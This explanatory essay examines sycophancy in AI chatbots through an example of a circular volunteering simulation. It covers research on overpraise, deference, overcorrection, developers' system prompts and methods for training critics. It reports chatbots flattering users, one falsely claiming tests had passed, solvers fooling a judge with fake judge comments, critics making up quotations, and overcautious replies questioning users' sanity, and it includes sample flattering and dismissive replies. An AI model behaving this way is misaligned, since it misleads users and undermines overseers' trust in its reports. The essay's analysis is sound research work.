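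*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises the sycophancy studies it reviewed because none had measured how people perceive the behaviour. In the praise study, the annotators were two of its authors. Two experienced schoolteachers, working without the study's guidelines, agreed only moderately with those annotators, so the exact percentages depend on whose standards one adopts.

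The economics questions came from a test with an answer key, while the moral reasoning consisted of open-ended arguments. A home-made theory has elements of both. Anyone can check the listening paper's arithmetic, but the user is asking whether its theory is good, and there is no answer key for that.

Other results from the praise study suggest that models would respond to the theory as they did to moral reasoning. Models most often overpraised insight, calling ordinary remarks "nuanced" or original, and a theory is more likely to draw that kind of praise than a sum is. Human annotators judged that Sonnet 4.6 also overpraised a quarter of the vague, profound-sounding statements in the test. One of these was "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which is similar in style to "once resonance is reached". Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised the rate of excessive praise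 in all four models, from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude.

This is an analogy, since nobody in the study submitted a simulation. The moral arguments were also longer than the economics answers and gave a model more to compliment, so the missing answer key may not be the whole explanation. If it is an important part, the user could get a more candid reply by asking a question with a right answer, such as which lines of the code make the treated towns different.

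### What a long conversation adds

A language model processes the conversation so far each time it replies. By the third evening of work on the listening paper, that conversation includes the chatbot's own statements that 1.5 is reasonable and that the three mechanisms fit together well. Later replies build on these statements as if they were established facts. The user may also tell a new chatbot that "an AI analysis confirmed the 2.34", which presents the first chatbot's agreement as outside support.

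Models give weight to a user's report of what a tool returned. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared the effect of a wrong answer from a lookup tool with that of a user merely saying the tool had returned it. The user's statement moved most models nearly as much as the actual tool output.

Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Bhattacharjee and co-authors gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to get them to agree, and placed different material before the messages.

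| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 points |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |

The personal conversations had an effect even when they came from a different (synthetic) person. The profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Many chatbots now keep such profiles in a memory feature, so earlier conversations may still affect a new chat.

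How users presented themselves made a larger difference than any of this. With no added material, models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement 34.2% of the time, and with users who seemed open to it 14.0% of the time.

These experiments used fixed conversations unrelated to the claim being judged. They didn't test a chatbot that had endorsed a theory for a week before being asked to judge it, and the effect could well be larger in that case.

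Two formal models describe how a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's claims. In each round of the conversation modeled in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, the user voices a hypothesis, choosing more probable ones more often. The sycophantic chatbot picks the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in that hypothesis. The user then updates, assuming the chatbot is impartial. The chatbot would have backed the opposite claim just as readily, so it isn't designed to convince the user of anything in particular.

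To see why this doesn't average out, suppose, as a simplification, that every reply doubles the user's odds on the claim they just made, whether that was "the theory is right" or "the theory is wrong".

| User's initial belief in the theory | Chance of ending up convinced of it |
|---|---|
| 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 80% |
| 80% | 96% |

A user who leans towards the theory voices it more often, gets more support for it, and leans further, whether or not the theory is true. The user's only mistake is to treat the replies as evidence. If a chatbot would endorse the theory either way, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the theory is true.

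*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the same loop as a dynamical system. In the model, the user's biases and love of flattery combine with the chatbot's sycophancy to create two stable states of belief, one of them delusional. In such a system, a small push wears off, and only a large one moves a person from one state to the other. This would fit the LessWrong commenter who read the warning post and carried on. Neither model estimates how many real users end up delusional.

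### Whether some deference is reasonable

The user could object that a chatbot should take their word for some things. They know the town, and they may know of a study the model has never seen. A sensible adviser changes their mind when a client supplies new information.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four recent models multiple-choice questions, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models often accepted the claim when it came from the user, but far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's. On their account, a sycophantic model does something useful by revising its answer in light of new information, but it gives one kind of information too much weight.

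They also tested whether models were seeking the user's approval. They told the model in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that models change their answers to please a user who will read them. Preference training could still be a cause, because a model rewarded for agreeing could have learned a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

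In the listening case, the researchers' account fits better when the model accepts the user's claim that the 1.5 came from a trial, giving that claim too much weight, than when it calls the paper groundbreaking. No new information explains that praise. The researchers found no consistent evidence that giving way on facts and giving overly positive feedback share a mechanism.

### Overcorrection

If deference and useful updating are linked, a less sycophantic model may also be more stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured both by presenting models with false claims on questions the models had initially got right, and true claims on questions they had initially got wrong.

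| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

On a test that measures only sycophancy, Opus 5 looks far better. But it also resisted the credible source about three times in four, including when the source was right. If a user found a proper randomised trial with a multiplier of 1.5 and told a model like this about it, the model might still call the number invented.

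Part of the gap between the two models could reflect how readily each changes its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also changed one model at a time, for example by adding an instruction not to defer to the user. The instruction didn't mention other sources, but models also deferred less to those sources, and this drop was closely correlated with the drop in deference to the user.

The same link appeared inside two small open models. Setting 1,000 of their billions of weights to zero made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities almost unchanged, but it also made them less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. The simple remedies tested therefore involve a real trade-off, though better training may be able to reduce sycophancy without making models reject correct information.

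A model can also object by reflex because of how someone frames the request. One commenter on eggsyntax's LessWrong post reported that GPT-5 Pro ranked a long, largely machine-written text first when asked to compare it with several well-known essays. When the prompt instead described the task as filtering out spam from cranks, ChatGPT classed the text as crank work. The second verdict was closer to the truth, but the prompt had more or less given ChatGPT that answer.

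Overcorrection is most personal when a model treats a user's enthusiasm as a sign of mental illness. In 2025, some users of Claude complained about reminders to avoid flattery and watch for signs of mania or psychosis, which Anthropic's software inserted into long chats. They said Claude turned cold halfway through a project and began to question their mental health. We can't tell from these complaints how often this happened or how many people the reminders helped, though Allan Brooks might have welcomed one.

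These misreadings are hard to avoid whenever the condition is rare and the signs are vague. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 people who arrive excited about a theory are unwell, and that a model recognises 9 of them but also misreads 10% of the others. It will raise concerns about their health with 9 people who are unwell and 99 who are not. Those 99 also get no help with their theory, because the conversation is now about them.

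### The argument from base rates

A model might justify a quick dismissal on the grounds that nearly all such theories are wrong. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* starts from the same premise. Most new scientific ideas turn out to be false, even those of professionals, and far more people have been fooled by a chatbot than have made a discovery with one. Anyone who believes they have a breakthrough should therefore suspect that they have been fooled, however convincing it feels.

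The post treats this only as a reason to check. Its first check is to decide how much weight a new answer will get, then show the work to a leading model that has never seen it, with memory switched off. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal who wrote the work, which is sensible because the five assistants that Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested in 2023 gave warmer feedback when users said they had written or liked a text. The post also warns against taking a critical answer back to the old chatbot, which will probably explain it away. In a long discussion, the new chatbot may also start to explain away criticism once the user's messages show which answer they want.

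A favourable answer from a fresh model should not count for much. If one such breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and a model approves 90% of the real ones and 10% of the rest, its approval raises the probability that a breakthrough is real from 0.1% to only about 0.9%. Actual models may be less accurate. Another commenter tried the prompt on their own essay about ageing and cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty. The post's second check, a prediction registered in advance and then tested, could change the probability much more.

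Commenters objected to that second check. One pointed out that plenty of good science has no specific, quantitative hypothesis, such as building instruments, collecting observations, or finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Readers might feel that the standards were "just there to try to win an argument". The commenter preferred to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to others. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but replied that people who have been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

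Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on what the paper claims. The demand for a test is fair here because the listening paper says that a programme had a measurable effect, but it would not be fair if the paper only proposed a new way to classify volunteers.

Base rates also depend on the claim. A prior of one in 1,000 might suit a theory of quantum gravity, but a critic would be badly wrong to apply it to the claim that a listening programme slightly raises volunteering. That claim could easily be true, even though the simulation gives no reason to think so.

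The larger problem with dismissing papers by base rate is that it doesn't separate good papers from bad ones in the same group. A model that rejects everything outsiders bring rejects both, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the praise of a model that likes everything. A critic can use the base rate to decide how much evidence to ask for, but that evidence can only come from the work itself.

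Another commenter doubted that language models could produce or verify new ideas at all. eggsyntax thought this too strong even in 2025, and added a note to the post saying that a chatbot's involvement is no reason to reject an idea. Events bore this out in 2026, when AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

People believed those results because readers and proof-checking software could check them line by line. Checking a result also means finding out whether it is new. The blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes showing Gemini 3.0 a physics paper written with GPT's help. Gemini hailed it as a breakthrough until its author mentioned earlier work, and then "immediately changed its tune".

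AI's success in mathematics gives limited support to the listening paper. A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and the problem is in the paper's own premises.

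## How to tell someone that their model is circular

The listening simulation doesn't show that the programme works, and the paper isn't ready for the town council. But another chatbot has already told this person that the work is good, so a reply should give them a way to choose between the two opinions rather than merely disagree.

### The parts of a good reply

Most of these parts take only a sentence or two:

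1. Restate the claim accurately. The listening code is harmless as an illustration and worthless as evidence of a 2.34-fold increase, so the verdict depends on which of these the user is claiming. If the critic has misread the paper, the user can correct it at once.
2. Give the most damaging fault first. The paper also lacks a source for its baseline, and its results change slightly from run to run because the code doesn't fix the random numbers. A user who gets the circularity as one point in a list of ten can fix the other nine and feel that the paper is nearly ready.
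3. Point to the line or number. "The model makes strong assumptions" is true of almost every model. "These three lines apply only to the treated towns" could be wrong, and the user can look.
4. Offer a check the user can run. They have no particular reason to trust the new chatbot over the old one, but they can trust what their own program prints.
5. Say what survives, so that the user knows what to keep. Here that includes the hypothesis and the choice of a measurable outcome, hours of volunteering.
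6. Say what would change the verdict. The user then knows what to look for, and the critic can't keep inventing new objections as the user answers the old ones.
7. Match confidence to what the critic checked.

A critic of the listening paper can easily sound too confident or too hesitant in the last part, because they know some things for certain and others hardly at all.

| Statement | What the critic checked | Suitable wording |
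|---|---|---|
| The 2.34 is the product of three typed-in numbers | Read the code and reran it | "It is" |
| The multipliers have no source | Read the paper | "The paper doesn't give one" |
| The programme won't double volunteering | Nothing directly | "I doubt it, but I have no data from towns" |

A critic that can't run code should say that it expects the ratio to fall to 1, not that the ratio did. Allan Brooks's trouble began partly because a chatbot reported that tests had succeeded when they hadn't.

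### Three replies to the listening paper

A flattering reply might read:

> This is impressive work. Your framework combines three mechanisms that people usually study separately, and a 2.34-fold increase across 20,000 towns with p below 0.001 is striking. The code is clean and computes the statistics correctly. Before you send it to the council, you could add a short limitations section noting that the multipliers are assumptions. A chart would also help. Would you like me to draft the executive summary?

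A dismissive one might read:

> This isn't science. Simulations can't tell you anything about the real world, and theories people develop with chatbots are almost always worthless. Words like "resonance" are a classic sign of pseudoscience. You clearly don't have the training to advise a council on this. I suggest taking a break from the project and talking to someone you trust.

And a sound one:

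> I wouldn't send this to the council yet. The paper's main claim is that the listening programme multiplies volunteering by 2.34, but the simulation doesn't test that. It multiplies hours in the treated towns by 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.34. You can check this by changing all three numbers to 1 and rerunning the code. When I did that, the ratio fell to 1.00, and with all three at 0.8, the programme appears to halve volunteering. The code assumes your hypothesis, so it can't be evidence for it. The hypothesis might still be right. The paper doesn't give a source for the three numbers, and a good study behind them would change my view of the 2.34. You could ask the council to test the idea by drawing lots to pick five of ten neighbourhoods, running the visits there for six months, and comparing logged hours with the other five. That should be enough to detect a doubling, though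 not a small gain. I can help you turn the paper into a one-page proposal.

Several statements in the flattering reply are true, including the one about the statistics. It also mentions the fault, that the multipliers are assumptions, but only as advice about a limitations section, after calling the result striking. A user could follow every suggestion in the reply and still send the council the same false claim, accompanied by a chart.

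The dismissive reply gives better advice, because the user shouldn't send the paper, but its reasons are bad. Simulations can teach people about the world, as Schelling's did about segregation, and the critic knows nothing about the user's training. The last sentence hints at a mental health problem without evidence. If the user knows that one of these statements is false, they have a fair excuse for ignoring the rest, and they still haven't learned that their model's result of 2.34 is just the product of its inputs, 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2.

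If the multipliers had come from a large randomised trial, with a citation, the sound reply would need rewriting, but the flattering and dismissive ones could stay as they are. A developer could quickly test any critique by asking which sentences would have to change if the work were good.

The sound reply leaves out the p-value, the undefined "resonance" and the possibility that the network and feedback mechanisms overlap. These are real faults, but the user would gain little from fixing them while the 2.34 is still built in. The critic can raise them later if the user wants to keep working on the theory.

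### When the user objects

Suppose the user comes back a week later with something new. They have found a report from another town, where the council drew lots to decide which streets staff would visit. Residents of the visited streets logged 20% more hours than residents of the others, with a 95% range of 5% to 35%. A good critic should now change its advice:

> That changes my answer. If the report matches your description, there's now real evidence that the programme works, and I'd send the council a paper about it, but not the current one. The trial measured everything the visits led to, including people recruiting friends and people staying because they saw results, so the 20% replaces all three multipliers, and the paper should use 1.2 instead of 2.34. A 20% rise would give your town about 24,000 extra hours a year, worth £240,000 if the council values an hour at £10, for a cost of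 £60,000. At the bottom of the range, 5%, the programme would only break even. I haven't seen the report, so I'd check how many streets it covered and who recorded the hours. Your town may also respond differently.

The critic had said in advance that a good study would change its view, so it can't fairly dismiss one now. The trial contradicts the simulation's headline number, but the simulation is as circular as before, so the critic has no reason to drop that criticism.

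The critic should answer a new argument even when it fails. If the user had said that every simulation contains its own conclusion, the critic would need to explain why Schelling's model is informative and this one isn't, but wouldn't need to change the verdict.

Now suppose that the user rejects the 1.2. They have spent weeks on the theory, they know that 2.34 is right, and the critic isn't listening. This message contains no new evidence or argument, so the reply can be short:

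> I know you've put weeks into this. I looked at the 2.34 again, and my view hasn't changed, because it's still the product of three numbers without a source. If you can tell me where one of them came from, I'll reconsider. The trial gives you a much stronger case than the simulation, and I can draft the council paper around the trial now.

The critic can tell these cases apart by asking whether the message would have changed the verdict if it had come with the original paper. The trial would have changed it, but the critic would have assessed the code the same way however many weeks it took to write.

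Insistence can still be slightly informative, because someone who is very sure may know something they haven't mentioned. The reply therefore asks where the numbers came from, but it should ask only once. A critic that keeps asking will seem to be looking for a reason to give in, and one that repeats the whole critique more firmly turns a disagreement about code into a contest.

### What changes people's minds

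The best-known evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of a belief comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed one. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those particular reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

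A 20% drop would take someone from 80% confidence to 64%. That is large for a short conversation, but a user who moved that far might still send the paper. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on the listening theory. The user came up with it and may have told friends about it, whereas most people who believe a conspiracy theory didn't invent it. The study's participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, and nobody was waiting for them to submit anything.

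The critic of the listening paper can ask the user to change three numbers in the simulation and see what happens. GPT-4 Turbo lacked this advantage because past events like the moon landing can't be rerun.

Two follow-ups looked at why the conversations work. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers found that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with 955 people. They varied whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and whether the model used a human-like conversational tone. Neither difference had a significant effect on how much belief fell. Both results suggest that a critic is better off focusing on the three lines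 of code than on building rapport.

These experiments don't show that tone never matters, because they paid people to stay. An unpaid user may leave after a rude reply, before reaching the evidence.

In a third follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without safety training raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version gave similar results. People rated the model more positively when it promoted the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. But as the flattering reply illustrates, a chatbot can do some harm even with accurate statements.

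A user's agreement is weak evidence that the critic was right. This is another reason to give users a check, because its result depends on the code and not on how well the critic argues.

All these studies used models that are now old, and no one seems to have run a similar experiment on people who had built their own simulations. The obvious design would be to give each person one of the three kinds of reply at random, then record whether they reran the code and what they sent to the council.

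### What people like, and what warmth costs

People tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people about conflicts in their personal lives. Sycophantic replies left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those replies higher, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

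Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 participants. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and saw it as unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. A user who is correctly told that their model is circular may therefore conclude that the chatbot is biased against their theory.

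The same study suggests a solution. The agreeable chatbot influenced people's views mainly by choosing one-sided facts, but they enjoyed it mainly because they felt validated. If these effects can be separated, a critic could acknowledge the user's effort and good intentions while giving a full account of the facts. Conflicts and politics are a poor guide to simulations, though, because they rarely involve a number that both sides can recalculate.

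Training a model to be warm may make that separation harder. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five models with versions trained to give warmer replies, using questions with known answers. Error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average for the warm versions, and the gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm versions were also about 40% more likely to go along with a user's false belief. Versions trained to be cold showed no general loss of accuracy, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result.

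This finding is about one way of training whole models, and it doesn't mean that a kind sentence makes a critique less accurate. The sound reply would be just as correct with "I like what you're trying to do for the town" at the start. But a model may drift towards whatever conclusion is easiest to say warmly. A sensible precaution is to settle the verdict before choosing the wording, then check that the wording hasn't changed it.

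### What developers ask for

Some AI companies publish the standards they want their models to meet. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions it places before every conversation in its apps. These prompts don't apply to products that other developers build on Claude.

The 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, in Anthropic's *System prompts*, covered the listening paper's situation almost exactly. It had Claude evaluate theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them", respectfully point out errors and missing evidence, and present its critiques as its own opinion. Presenting a critique as opinion suits a judgement about whether the theory is promising, but it would be misleading for the product of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, which is arithmetic.

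Anthropic left this passage out of its prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 later that year. It is also missing from the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which asks for a warm tone and a willingness to push back "constructively, with kindness, empathy". The prompts don't include a reason, but Anthropic may have decided that training had made the longer passage unnecessary.

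Two other instructions in the Opus 5 prompt could get in the way of a good critique. One is that Claude generally shouldn't quote or paraphrase the user's message unless asked, because this can seem rude. That is reasonable in ordinary conversation, but a critic reviewing a paper has to say which claim and which lines it means. "Generally" leaves room for this, and a request to check a paper arguably counts as asking. The sound reply keeps its restatement to half a sentence.

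The other instruction is to keep disclaimers brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. A model that treats the circularity as a disclaimer, rather than as the main answer, will therefore give it only a clause, as in the flattering reply.

Under a September instruction in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing" if it has no real basis for a specific figure. A chatbot that followed this strictly would never have supplied the 1.5 that started the trouble, though it might also have refused to give a labelled guess.

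Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, states the general principle that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The flattering reply is a fair example of dishonest diplomacy, even though it contains few outright falsehoods.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, included a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the user-level rules, which are defaults that a user can ask the model to change. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported at the time that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to act as a "firm sounding board" and not just hand out praise.

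The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, so it has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of its detailed guidance on style.

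Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty in this sense supports matching the critic's confidence to what it checked. Human agency is a good argument for giving the user a check to run, since a user who has changed the multipliers once can do the same with the next simulation.

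Faithfulness to human intent is harder to apply. The user wants the council to accept the paper, and presumably also wants more people to volunteer. A flattering reply helps get the paper accepted only until a councillor asks where the 1.5 came from, while a sound reply helps bring in more volunteers. A model can't determine from the values alone which aim to put first.

Worked examples could help with that, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He thought the old version was solid and considers the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

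None of this is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a description of the company's models and partly a target for them. Anthropic's instructions are also only requests, which a model may not follow in a long conversation.

### Someone who only wants help with the code

Suppose a user pastes in the code for a simulation and asks only how to make it run faster. The critic should answer that question first, and well. Whether to add anything depends on what the user plans to do with the output. Someone practising Python doesn't need a lecture on circularity. If the file is called `council_evidence.py`, one or two sentences are justified: "By the way, the ratio will always be about 2.34, because that's the product of the three multipliers. If you're planning to use it as evidence, I can explain why that's a problem."

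If the user then says that they only want the speed-up, the critic should drop the subject. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* similarly proposes that AI advisers should state their disagreement, give a reason and move on without lecturing, and that they should still help, because the decision belongs to the user.

That rule works less well if the user next asks the critic to polish the sentence "The programme produces a 2.34-fold increase in volunteering". The user may decide what to send, but the councillors who will read the sentence and spend the money aren't in the conversation. The critic can still help by offering "If the programme has the three effects assumed here, volunteering would rise 2.34-fold" and explaining why it changed the wording. Not mentioning the change would be a mistake, since the user might not notice that the paper now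 claims something different.

The older October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had the model follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. An overconfident sentence in a council paper probably isn't in any of those categories, so it is better to object plainly and offer an accurate alternative than to refuse.

### A beginner

With a beginner, the critic should make fewer points and use fewer technical terms, but give the same verdict. Telling a 15-year-old that the simulation proves the programme works would be as false as telling a professor the same thing, and probably more harmful, because the student may carry the misunderstanding into the next project.

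The critic can also use the check to teach, by asking the student to set the three multipliers to 1 and guess the ratio before running the program. A student who guesses 1 already understands the problem, and one who guesses 2 will learn about it from the result. The critic can also praise the student's work without suggesting that the result is true, because writing a first program that compares two groups of simulated towns is an achievement for someone who couldn't program last month.

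### A user in distress

If the user writes that they have hardly slept for three days, left their job to work on the theory, and don't know what they will do if it is wrong, a complete critique can wait. The Opus 5 prompt has Claude put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of the task, and both current Claude prompts allow it to validate a person's emotions "without validating false beliefs".

The critic can respond to the lost sleep and the job first, and ask whether there is someone the person can talk to today. It shouldn't tell them that the simulation is fine. That would comfort them for an evening, but they might then send the paper or spend more of their savings. If they ask directly, it is kinder to say briefly that the simulation doesn't show that the programme works, that the idea could still be right, and that none of it has to be settled tonight. The critic can also suggest putting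 off anything that is hard to undo, such as emailing the council.

Under Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should avoid making claims about anyone's mental state, but should also share its concerns openly if it notices signs of mania or psychosis. A critic can do both by mentioning what the person has reported, such as three days with little sleep, without attaching a diagnosis. According to the prompt, reasonable disagreement isn't a sign of detachment from reality, so a user who is merely excited about the listening theory, or annoyed by the criticism, should get a reply about the theory.

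In the warmth study, training models to be warm increased their errors most when users were sad, so a warm model may be especially likely to tell a distressed user that a false belief is true.

### A theory the model can't assess

Some submissions will include parts the critic can't check, perhaps because the theory depends on specialised mathematics or the simulation needs a week on a computer cluster. The critic should then separate what it checked from what it couldn't. It may still be able to confirm that the units match, or trace the headline number back to an input, without knowing whether the theory is right. Finding that a parameter was set by hand takes much less expertise than judging whether its value is plausible.

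For the rest, "I can't tell" is a complete answer if the critic also says what would settle the question and who might know. The critic shouldn't praise or reject the theory for being hard to follow. If the user wants to know whether the idea is new, the critic can search for earlier work on the same problem and report what it finds. This is more useful than a yes or no from memory, because the user can read the earlier work and see how much of their theory it already contains.

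Before judging a claim that uses a vague term such as "resonance", the critic should ask what someone in the town would see or count when resonance happens. If the user has no answer, the critic has nothing to assess yet.

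## Training models to find real faults and leave sound work alone

A developer who wants a model to reliably give the listening paper's author a sound reply has to decide what to reward in training, and some rewards that look sensible produce a bad critic.

### One-sided rewards

Suppose a critic thinks a simulation is circular with probability p. If it earns a point for each real fault it reports and loses nothing for a false alarm, objecting earns p on average and staying quiet earns nothing. Objecting is then the better choice even when p is 1%, so training teaches the critic to object to everything. If a real fault earns a points and a false alarm costs b, objecting pays only when

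p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b)

The critic should object when it is more than 50% sure a fault is real if the penalty for a false objection equals the reward for a correct one, and when it is at least 80% sure if the penalty is four times the reward.

Rewarding user approval causes the opposite problem. If users prefer praise whether or not their work is sound, a critic trained hard enough on their ratings will never point out a fault.

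Removing approval from the reward may not be enough, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later rise was in OLMo 3, which went from agreeing with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% after a final stage of training on checkable answers. So a developer who switches to objective rewards still has to measure sycophancy afterwards.

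### Debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a critic gained reward only when its target lost it. One model played both roles, answering a mathematics problem as the solver and attacking the answer as the critic. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged eight times whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

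The solver became more accurate when it trained with a critic, peaking at 74.7% and staying near that level. Without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers, without using those answers.

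The critic's results are less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, and by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as one instructed to make the strongest case against the solver, because both had the same reward.

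Kenton and colleagues also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Debate may therefore be a good way to train models that write simulations, but its critic would be a poor choice for a user whose simulation is sound.

In a side experiment, the critic received rewards for classifying answers as right or wrong in agreement with the true labels. It learned this reasonably well, but learning to persuade the judge of the true verdict was much slower.

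### Critique-RL

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method around that kind of verdict. One model, the actor, answers a question. A second model, the critic, judges the answer and suggests improvements, and the actor then revises it. The method trains only the critic, which starts as a model already trained to imitate 6,000 example critiques.

They first tried three indirect rewards, which depend on the actor's answers but not on the critic's verdict. The function correct(·) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

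| Reward | Formula | Resulting critic |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | correct(revision) | Too conservative |
| Change | correct(revision) − correct(original) | Too conservative |
| Correction | 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, 0 if the revision is wrong | Too aggressive |

The conservative critics protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones, while the aggressive critic fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

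An invented example shows how the rewards could do this. Of 100 original answers, 70 are right. If the critic always asks for changes, the actor corrects 9 of the 30 wrong answers and makes 14 of the 70 right ones wrong.

| Total reward | Approve everything | Always ask for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 70 | 65 |
| Change | 0 | −5 |
| Correction | 14 | 20.2 |

The first two rewards favour approval and the third favours objection, even though the actor behaves identically in all three rows. The refinement and change rewards differ only by correct(original), which the critic can't affect, so it makes sense that they produced similar critics.

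Critique-RL deals with this in two stages. Stage one ignores the revision and rewards the critic for a correct verdict on the original answer:

stage one = [verdict matches correct(original)] − β × KL(from the starting critic)

The term in square brackets is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the critic's outputs have drifted from an earlier version's. Penalizing this drift keeps training stable.

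Stage two adds a reward for a successful revision and keeps the reward for the verdict:

stage two = correct(revision) + β₁ × [verdict matches correct(original)] − β₂ × KL(from the stage-one critic)

The last two terms stop the critic from forgetting how to judge while it learns to advise. (Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.)

In these results, the actor and the critic were both built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. CTRL is an earlier method that uses an indirect reward.

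| Test | Accuracy without a critic | With CTRL | With Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, CTRL | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over using no critic, compared with 3.9 points over CTRL. The average gain over no critic was 5.70 points on two mathematics tests outside the training data, and most of it came from the easier test.

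Both stages improved accuracy. With a smaller model on MATH, accuracy was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without stage one and 45.9% without stage two. Removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from stage two lowered the share of correct verdicts on AQuA from 69.9% to 61.6%.

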